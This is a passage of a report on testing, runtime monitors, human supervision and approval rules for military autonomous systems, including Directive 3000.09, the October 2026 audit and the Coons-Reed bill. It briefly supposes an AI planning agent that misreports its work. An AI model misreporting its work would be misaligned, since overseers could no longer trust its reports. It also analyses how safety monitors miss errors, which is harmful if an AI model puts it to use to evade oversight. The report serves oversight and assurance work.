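The system works partly because it intervenes so late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and needless recoveries would give them a reason to use the system's override. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of tests, and flew the last test over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Testers could gather this much evidence because they could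 create the danger at will by pointing an aircraft at the ground.

Pilots at first resisted the system, but in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, a NASA engineer named Skoog describes "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. This is one developer's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that pilots came to trust the system by using it. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in December 2026 that the defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to the country's F-16s.

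### Why lawful targeting is harder to monitor

An attack is lawful only if it meets several conditions. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and spare people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They must also refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. A monitor that enforced these rules would need much more than a map and a height reading:

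| What a monitor needs | "Do not hit the ground" | "Attack only lawful targets" |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable limit | Height above mapped terrain | The identity and conduct of people, and the value of the attack |
| A prediction | How an aircraft flies | Where people will be when the weapon arrives |
| A safe backup | Roll level and pull up | Hold fire, which may leave troops undefended |
| Feedback on errors | Immediate | Late, or never if nobody inspects the site |

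Runtime assurance depends on the monitor being simpler than the main controller, so that engineers can verify it. But a monitor for lawful targeting would have to recognise a surrendering soldier at least as reliably as the weapon's own software does. It would probably need a neural network too, with the same verification problems. If both networks learned from similar photographs, they might misjudge the same person.

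A monitor can still enforce simpler limits by blocking any shot outside an approved area or period, or within a set distance of a hospital whose coordinates are on a list. This would reduce the number of unlawful attacks a faulty weapon could make, but it would not protect an ambulance on the road, because its coordinates are not on the list.

Researchers on self-driving cars are extending monitors in a similar way. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly prevent collisions and keep vehicles within the area where they may drive. It proposes also checking whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A computer can make these checks using a map and a record of what the vehicle has used, so they bring monitors closer to the purpose of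 a mission but do not solve the problem of judging people.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check a neural network's inputs rather than the vehicle's path. If an input differs too much from the training data, the monitor raises an alarm, and the vehicle can slow down or call for help. One method measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples. Another runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when their outputs conflict.

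These detectors can fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was. The networks rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than photographs of animals and vehicles. Larwood and colleagues suggest alerting operators when a system reaches the edge of its operating envelope, but acknowledge that this edge could be hard to detect.

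As with Patriot in Iraq, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is unsafe, and the detector catches 99% of unsafe decisions but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million decisions there are 100 unsafe ones, of which it catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. Reducing the false alarms changes this:

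| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million decisions | Genuine alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 99 | 50% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 99%, but a stricter threshold usually misses more unsafe decisions. Engineers could instead require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 98% of unsafe decisions with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and about half the alarms would be genuine. But low sun might confuse both detectors at once, so engineers have to measure how often the detectors fail together.

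Whether false alarms matter depends on what the alarm triggers. If the supply truck makes one decision a second, a 1% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds and a genuine one about every three hours. Slowing slightly at each alarm might be acceptable, but calling a human supervisor would not be, because the supervisor would soon learn to dismiss every call.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can also react to something harmless, such as a purple tent beside the road, and may miss a danger that looks familiar, such as a flood that resembles smooth tarmac in the truck's camera images. For hazards like the flood, a second type of sensor, such as a water-depth gauge, would help more than a better test of unfamiliarity.

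### Experiments on human supervision

The other safeguard is a person, but experiments show that automation can make people worse at noticing errors. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), 80 students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that pointed out events requiring a response. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without the aid. The tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking is called automation bias.

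With those figures, an aid that detects most events can still make overall performance worse. People working alone overlook 3% of events. If the aid misses one event in ten, and people using it overlook 41% of the events it misses, together they overlook about 4% of all events, even if the people respond to every alert. The aid has to miss fewer than about 7% of events before people do better with it than without it. The experiment is old and its subjects were students, so the exact threshold will not apply to a weapon crew, but any programme can make the same calculation using data from its own operators.

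*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, judged whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The robot's opinion was random, but when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in nearly three-fifths of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second.

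The robot's advice was random, so deferring to it could only do harm on average. A person who is right 70% of the time, and changes their mind in 60% of disagreements with random advice, ends up right only 58% of the time. Giving the robot a physical body made no difference to trust, and making it look more human increased trust modestly. The study is good evidence that people tend to defer to such advice, but its participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, so it is a poor guide to how often a trained crew would do so.

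Experience with AI also affects trust. Horowitz, who led the 2023 update of the weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. The researchers gave them advice, which they attributed to either a human analyst or an AI and described as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to accept its mistakes, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

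The most thorough measurements of takeover time come from civilian driving. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control of an automated car at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency and they could take their time. They typically took about four and a half seconds when they had nothing else to do and about six when they were reading, but the slowest took 25.7 seconds. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People reacted faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a device such as a phone.

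These times measure when people take the controls, which may be before they understand the situation. A remote pilot also has to allow for radio delay, and may have to work out which of several drones needs attention. Military programmes therefore need their own measurements. Wojton and Porter recommend testing representative groups of operators, with each person working under several conditions so that differences between individuals interfere less with the comparison. They also report that the Institute for Defense Analyses has validated a questionnaire on what contributes to trust, and that the Air Force Research Laboratory has developed one on whether people intend to rely on a system. A questionnaire alone is not enough, because an operator may express doubts about a machine and still approve everything it proposes.

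### When a supervisor can intervene

The boat shows how much earlier a person has to act than a monitor. If a supervisor needs six seconds to notice the problem and order a stop, the boat covers 120 metres before it begins to brake. It then needs another 100 metres in calm water or 200 in rough water:

| Who orders the stop | Distance needed in calm water | Distance needed in rough water |
|---|---|---|
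| Monitor, after 0.5 seconds | 110 metres | 210 metres |
| Human supervisor, after 6 seconds | 220 metres | 320 metres |

Designers could set an alert for the supervisor at 320 metres and let the monitor stop the boat at 210 if nobody has acted. This gives the supervisor time to use judgement, for example by steering round the buoys. But an earlier alert will more often be false, because many boats 320 metres from the line would have turned away anyway.

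Time helps a supervisor little without independent information. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, but their main evidence was the symbol the computer had put on the screen. A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion cannot check it. A separate camera view or a report from another aircraft gives the supervisor a chance to catch an error. The information must also be quick to understand. In December 2023, a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues based their invented airport example on this incident.

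Workload also limits how many machines one person can supervise. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, twenty drones fill all of a supervisor's time. Two drones will sometimes need attention at once, and the second must wait. With ten drones the supervisor is busy half the time, which leaves time to catch up after such overlaps, though a sudden attack might make all ten need attention at once. A test with one drone and one attentive operator would not reveal these workload problems.

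Finally, the supervisor needs a control that works. Jamming or hills can cut the link to a drone, and operators cannot recall most missiles after launch. A weapon that fires unless someone objects is unsupervised once it loses its link, so designers have to decide before the mission what the machine may do when nobody can reach it.

Supervisors can be expected to prevent harm when they have independent evidence, a working means of stopping the machine, and more time than the measured takeover time of ordinary operators, including slow ones. Landing an uncrewed cargo aircraft on a clear day may meet these conditions, but defending a ship against a missile that arrives in twenty seconds probably does not. In the missile case, the main human decision is whether and where to switch the system on.

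### Recording decisions as well as movements

When a safeguard does intervene, engineers need to find out why the main controller had gone wrong. Test teams routinely record what a vehicle's sensors detect and how the vehicle moves. Wojton and Porter recommend also recording the decisions in between, which they call cognitive instrumentation, throughout the system's life. Suppose the supply truck drives into a ditch. Records of its perception, goal and chosen procedure could separate faults that look identical from outside:

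| Recorded perception | Recorded goal | Recorded procedure | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road ahead | Follow the leader safely | Continue | Perception |
| Ditch ahead | Stay 20 metres behind the leader, wherever it goes | Continue | Goal |
| Ditch ahead | Follow the leader safely | Continue | Choice of procedure |
| Ditch ahead | Follow the leader safely | Brake | Brakes |

The same records could also help during a mission by showing a supervisor how the machine is currently interpreting the scene, or by revealing signs of enemy interference.

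Cognitive instrumentation works best when designers build the system from separate parts. A single large network that turns camera images directly into steering may have no stored value that means "ditch ahead". The guidebook acknowledges that cognitive instrumentation may not be enough to make AI components understandable, and that few resources for it exist. It can also add cost and complexity, and recording must not slow the system's decisions.

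The volume of data is another difficulty. A truck that records 100 megabytes a second produces about 2.9 terabytes in an eight-hour mission, and 100 trucks produce nearly 290 terabytes a day. Engineers could keep only the minute before and after each alarm, or 12 gigabytes per alarm, but they would lose the recordings of errors that set off no alarm. Keeping a random sample of ordinary driving as well would give them a chance of finding such errors and would show how often the truck faces each situation without trouble.

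Wojton and Porter want programmes to formally require both the instruments and a secure system for handling the data. An enemy who obtained the records could learn what the truck fails to detect, and one who altered them could hide an attack or cause engineers to train the next version on false examples. Encryption and access controls reduce these risks but slow the sharing of data between the units and companies that need it.

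### Incident reports and renewed testing

Users notice problems that no instrument was set to detect, so programmes need their reports as well as recordings. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they arrive before anyone is hurt. In US civil aviation, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Military operators have similar reasons to stay silent, since one who overrode a drone may fear blame for interrupting the mission. Programmes can also monitor operators for unusual patterns in how they accept a machine's decisions, as Larwood and colleagues suggest. For example, a crew that approves every recommendation within a second is probably not checking them.

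Failure counts from a whole fleet can reveal changes that one unit would miss, but only if the changes are large. Suppose 100 trucks complete 3,000 missions a month and fail on one mission in 1,000, which gives three expected failures a month. The programme investigates any month with seven or more, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the failure rate doubles, the count reaches seven in only 39% of months. If the rate rises fivefold, it reaches seven in 99% of months. Adding up several months would make a doubling easier to detect, but the trucks would keep failing at the higher rate in the meantime. If units report only half their failures, even a fivefold rise becomes harder to detect.

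Some dangers will not appear in these counts because they have not yet happened. To find them, the guidebook recommends regular exercises in difficult situations and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. This work costs money and takes machines and crews away from their normal duties. It also needs someone to be responsible for it, and three of the ten Pentagon projects in the recent audit could not confirm that anyone was responsible even for basic monitoring.

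A useful plan states what will trigger new tests and what the system may do until they are complete. If an enemy introduces a new jammer, for instance, the army could restrict its trucks to roads outside the jammer's range while testers try the software against a copy of the jammer. A monitor can enforce that restriction because a truck's position is easy to check against a map.

Even a successful safeguard such as Auto GCAS needs testing after it is fielded. According to Air Force Reserve Command, an Air Force flight test squadron tests fixes for problems users have found in the field. It is also working on computer cards that allow older F-16s to run the system, and on combining it with a second system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The combination needs its own tests because a manoeuvre to avoid another jet could send the aircraft towards a hillside.

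## How the evidence becomes a decision to field

Hazard lists, simulator runs, live trials, failure counts and monitor proofs each give different evidence about a system. Someone has to combine that evidence and decide whether the system is good enough to use. An assurance case is one way to organise that decision. In the United States, senior officials make the decision for certain autonomous weapons through a review.

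### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, the reasoning that connects them, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. A claim has to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "The truck is safe" is too vague because it leaves out where, when and compared with what.

Suppose an army wants to use the driverless supply truck in daytime convoys on closed, paved roads. The main claim is that in this use the truck will fail to stop for a person on no more than one mission in 100,000. Testers can't run 300,000 missions to show this, so the case relies on several smaller claims:

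| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found the serious hazards | Two teams did separate hazard analyses, and their lists largely agree | Both teams knew how convoys really operate |
| The main controller fails to stop for a person on at most one mission in 1,000 | 2,995 missions without a failure | People stepped into the road as often, and in the same ways, as they will in service |
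| The monitor misses at most one of these failures in 100 | 299 staged failures, all of which the monitor caught | The brakes work as well in service as they did in the tests |
| The army will notice if conditions change | A funded monitoring plan | Units report near misses |

If the controller and the monitor fail independently, the testers can multiply the limits in the second and third claims, so the truck fails to stop on at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 of its missions, or one in 100,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so they can have at least 90% confidence that both hold.

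Suppose a reviewer learns that the testers staged all 299 failures on dry tarmac. On a wet road the truck needs more distance to stop, and the monitor may brake too late every time. In rain, the evidence then supports only the controller's limit of one in 1,000, which is 100 times worse than the main claim. The other evidence is as good as before, but it cannot make up for the missing wet-road tests. The army can repeat the braking tests on wet roads, or narrow the claim to dry roads and keep the trucks parked when it rains.

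Reviewers can also estimate how sure they are of each claim. If they are 95% sure of each of the four, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or 81%. Suppose they then discover that nobody is assigned to read the near-miss reports, and their confidence in the fourth claim drops to 60%. The chance that all four are true falls to 51%. Even if the claims are related, that chance cannot exceed 60%, because the case depends on all of them, and another 10,000 test missions would not raise that limit.

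An assurance case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found it full of errors. It left about 40% of the hazards open, and people had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. A programme can reduce this danger by paying someone outside it to try to refute the case.

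### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not ask for an assurance case by name, but it lists things that officials must verify, and these work much like ready-made claims. The Department of Defense requires two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
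|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays and the training allow this |
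| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with a regime to monitor changes in conditions, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

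In the first review, reviewers must also check that the weapon is designed to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. They must check that its way of selecting targets takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.

A working group advises the three officials. Its members include the department's lawyers, AI office and independent test office, but none of these signs the approval. The directive sets no pass mark, so the officials decide how good the test results have to be.

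"Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, however the department bought it. A prototype counts as fielded if soldiers take it to war, but not if they only take it on an exercise. The department therefore can't avoid the definition by calling a weapon used in war a prototype, but a system could still spend years in "experiments" close to a conflict without counting as fielded.

The review applies to new autonomous weapons and to existing weapons that gain an autonomous mode. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If engineers retrain a weapon's neural network every month, somebody has to decide when the small changes add up to enough to require a new review, and the directive contains no rule for making that decision.

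### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would cover some jammers

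All of them still have to go through the directive's testing, and programmes are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt.

The second exemption makes military sense, because these weapons have existed for decades and there is no time to consult three senior officials when a missile will arrive in twenty seconds. But a Patriot battery defending a base against ballistic missiles would probably qualify, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing their crews. The exemption depends on the intended target, but these crews died because the system misidentified their aircraft as missiles. An exemption is therefore poor evidence that a weapon is low-risk.

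In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any such waiver. Until the end of 2029, another law requires an annual report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons, so the public cannot tell how often officials have refused to approve one.

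Public statements about the directive can also mislead. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement attributing to the directive the position that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each target, which the directive does not require. The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

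### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may be replaced, because in June 2026 the president ordered an update by 3 September. The Office of Senator Gallego quotes the order as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In late July, Tan was still discussing what the update should contain, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

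The department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does. Until a new version appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules. The most important details for testers in any new version will be whether it keeps the second review and whether it still requires the officials to see test results instead of plans.

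### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence addresses similar issues in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, sets rules for the whole department. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons, so it covers programs that plan supply routes or sort intelligence, which the American directive would not cover.

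JSP 936 covers a system from planning and requirements through data, testing and integration to use and later changes. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams have to assess ethical risks as well as technical ones. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British defence has long required safety cases, so its teams are more used to presenting evidence as an argument.

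The broader British scope suits the AI agents that armed forces are now buying, since a planning agent that misreports its work can cause harm without firing anything. The American review is narrower but more definite, because it specifies which officials must approve a weapon and gives them a checklist. This makes it easier to establish afterwards who accepted what. An ideal system would combine the two, with light checks on all AI and review by named senior officials for weapons that can kill without further approval. But the written rules in both countries show only what each ministry wants its projects to do.

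### What the October 2026 audit found

The best recent evidence on American practice is the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 audit of the US defence department's "Responsible AI" programme. The programme has six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, requirements and workforce. The department set them out in a 2021 memo and followed it in 2022 with a plan of 64 actions. The memo is not binding, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the department had signalled that people should implement it.

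The auditors surveyed ten components of the department and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten included the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, along with intelligence agencies and two commands. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025 and gives these results:

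| Topic | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

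Four components had identified no risks. Their projects may be harmless, or nobody may have looked for risks, and the survey results cannot distinguish between the two. An answer of "don't know" also does not mean that nobody will monitor the system, because some projects were at an early stage, when the person answering might reasonably not know.

The ten projects are also under 3% of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher. The auditors surveyed one project per component, and they warn against extending the results to the whole department. Three out of ten in a random sample would be consistent with anything from 7% to 65% of all projects, and even that range does not apply here because the sample was not random.

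In the survey, at least three components could not confirm that anyone would keep monitoring a particular system, which is enough to show that some projects have not settled the matter. For an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, the same answer just before fielding should stop approval, because officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place. For an intelligence tool outside the directive, there may be nothing to stop the project from going ahead.

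The audit's other findings concern the central programme itself, so they do not depend on the sample. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 planned actions were unfinished. The resulting 55% completion rate does not measure the programme's effectiveness, because it counts minor and vital actions equally. The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

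These gaps had practical effects. Military Times reports that four components told the auditors they had run into problems during the council's absence that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny adds that the Marine Corps had no access to the responsible-AI tools on its classified networks, and that the Air Force found that suppliers' models lacked transparency. An assurance case for such a model would lack evidence about its data and design.

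GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ. The survey predates the department's January 2026 AI strategy, so it cannot show whether that strategy has improved or worsened practice.

### The independent test office

An assurance case needs a critic who does not depend on the programme's success. In the Pentagon, this is mainly the job of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 because it doubted the services would judge their own weapons strictly. The office approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports on the results to the secretary and Congress. Under the directive, it also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding.

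In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The order cut the office's government staff of 94 by about half and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress, including Senator Jack Reed, said the cut would weaken oversight of weapons.

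The office had more than 200 programmes on its oversight list. With 46 people, that is more than four programmes each, even if they all did nothing else. The services' own test organisations still run the trials, so the cut does not mean that half the testing stopped. But autonomous weapons need more of the work that an independent office does, such as checking whether a simulator leaves out something the weapon bases its decisions on. That work takes specialists with time to study one system closely. The figure of 46 is the office's planned size under the order, and it may have gained or lost people since.

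The department's AI office has also lost some independence. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who also approves autonomous weapons for development. The move may help the AI office and the under secretary's staff share test tools, but it leaves fewer people in a position to object to the under secretary's plans.

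### The argument about speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, puts the department on a wartime footing and sets new deadlines for developing AI. In a speech that month, quoted by KJZZ, he said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The revised targeting doctrine of April, quoted by NDTV, says the pace of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

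On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots. An interim team called Project Agincourt is to test a new way of buying, in which operators work directly with companies and frontline units make more of the spending decisions. The command is still being planned, and the department needs legislation for it and aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo issued on 30 November set near-term deadlines for the work.

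The case for speed rests partly on the war in Ukraine, where, Hegseth argues, the side that adapts faster has the advantage. If an enemy changes its jammers every few weeks, a drone that spends a year in testing may be obsolete when it arrives. Soldiers can also die during the delay, doing dangerous jobs that a machine could have taken over. This is a serious argument, and a test programme that ignores the harm caused by waiting is incomplete.

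Others argue that sound testing makes adoption faster. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) notes that errors are cheapest to correct early. It recommends placing operators with developers, requiring companies to disclose how their systems work, and giving testers shared, validated simulators so that each programme does not have to build its own. It also suggests adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, since a crash puts fewer lives at risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In 2022, the department also described responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption.

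A simple calculation shows where the two sides really disagree. Suppose two soldiers a month die driving supply convoys, and driverless trucks would prevent these deaths. But the trucks may have a hidden fault that would kill three people a month for the six months it takes to find and fix it, or 18 in all. Testing would find the fault nine times out of ten, but two soldiers die for each month it takes. The table gives the expected deaths:

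| Chance of a hidden fault | Field now | Test for two months first | Test for one month first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

If testing takes two months, fielding the system at once is better than testing first unless the chance of a fault is above about 25%. If testers can do the same work in one month, the threshold falls to about 12%. At a 20% chance of a fault, faster testing therefore changes the right decision from fielding now to testing first.

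The calculation depends on the chance of a hidden fault, which nobody knows before testing. Someone who wants to skip the test has to guess it, and the record of the drone boats and of Uber's car suggests that organisations in a hurry guess too low. The calculation also leaves out faults that cause irreversible harm, such as an attack on an ally, and a short delay to test for these is usually worthwhile. It favours speed more when the machine is unarmed and cheap and the alternative is very dangerous for people.

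Neither side has good data on how testing affects the speed of adoption. CNAS makes recommendations but does not compare programmes that tested early with those that did not. Supporters of faster adoption have not published figures for lives lost to delay. Pilots quickly accepted the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system after very thorough testing, which fits the view that proven systems spread faster, but this is a single case.

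Suppliers can also slow or limit fielding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took action against the AI company Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's refusal is a crude check because it depends on the company and not on test results, but a supplier may know about weaknesses that a buyer has not yet found.

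### The Coons-Reed bill

The secretary of defense can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a law. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would put much of the review into law, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It is not hostile to autonomy, and its opening policy is to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight. Much of its list of requirements repeats the directive almost word for word, but it changes who decides and for how long:

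| | Directive of 2023 | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Similar weapons, and also "artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | Under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping or formal development |
| Second review | Three officials, before fielding | The same under secretary, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
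| How long approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the whole review in urgent need | Under secretary can waive only the updated legal review |

The three-year limit is an improvement, because a weapon's surroundings and enemies change even if its software does not. The bill would also make the department review weapons it had approved or exempted under the old process. Giving the decision to one under secretary is more doubtful. It would be quicker, but that official, who is responsible for promoting new technology, would no longer need the agreement of two others.

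The bill also sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail to act as designed. This wording is narrower than the directive's definition of failure, which includes a system that acts as designed but not as intended. The truck that halted in tall grass and the Learjet's thrust computer both acted as designed.

The bill would prohibit three uses: deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, monitoring or targeting people in the United States without a warrant, and using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It defines "appropriate" no more precisely than the directive does. It would let the department use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notified the defence committees, and received no objection within 30 days.

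The bill's exceptions could unintentionally exempt some weapons from its testing duties. Under the directive, a supervised weapon that defends a base does not need the senior review but still needs thorough testing. The bill's testing duties apply only to systems covered by its general policy, and the exceptions take such weapons out of that policy. The directive would still require the tests, but a later secretary could remove that requirement. A short amendment could apply the bill's testing duties to the excepted weapons.

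The bill makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that each system it covers works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If it covers hundreds of AI capabilities, as the department's count of 378 suggests, the director's office of 46 people could not examine each one in any depth. Unless the bill also provided more staff, the director would have to rely on evidence from the programmes.

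The bill does not appear to have become law. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but committee approval is an early step and does not show how much of the Coons-Reed text the panel adopted. Coons, Reed and Senator Mark Warner wrote on 21 September that they were concerned about agencies putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance. Military Times, covering the audit the following month, quoted Reed as still calling on Congress to provide "oversight, standards, and rules of the road".
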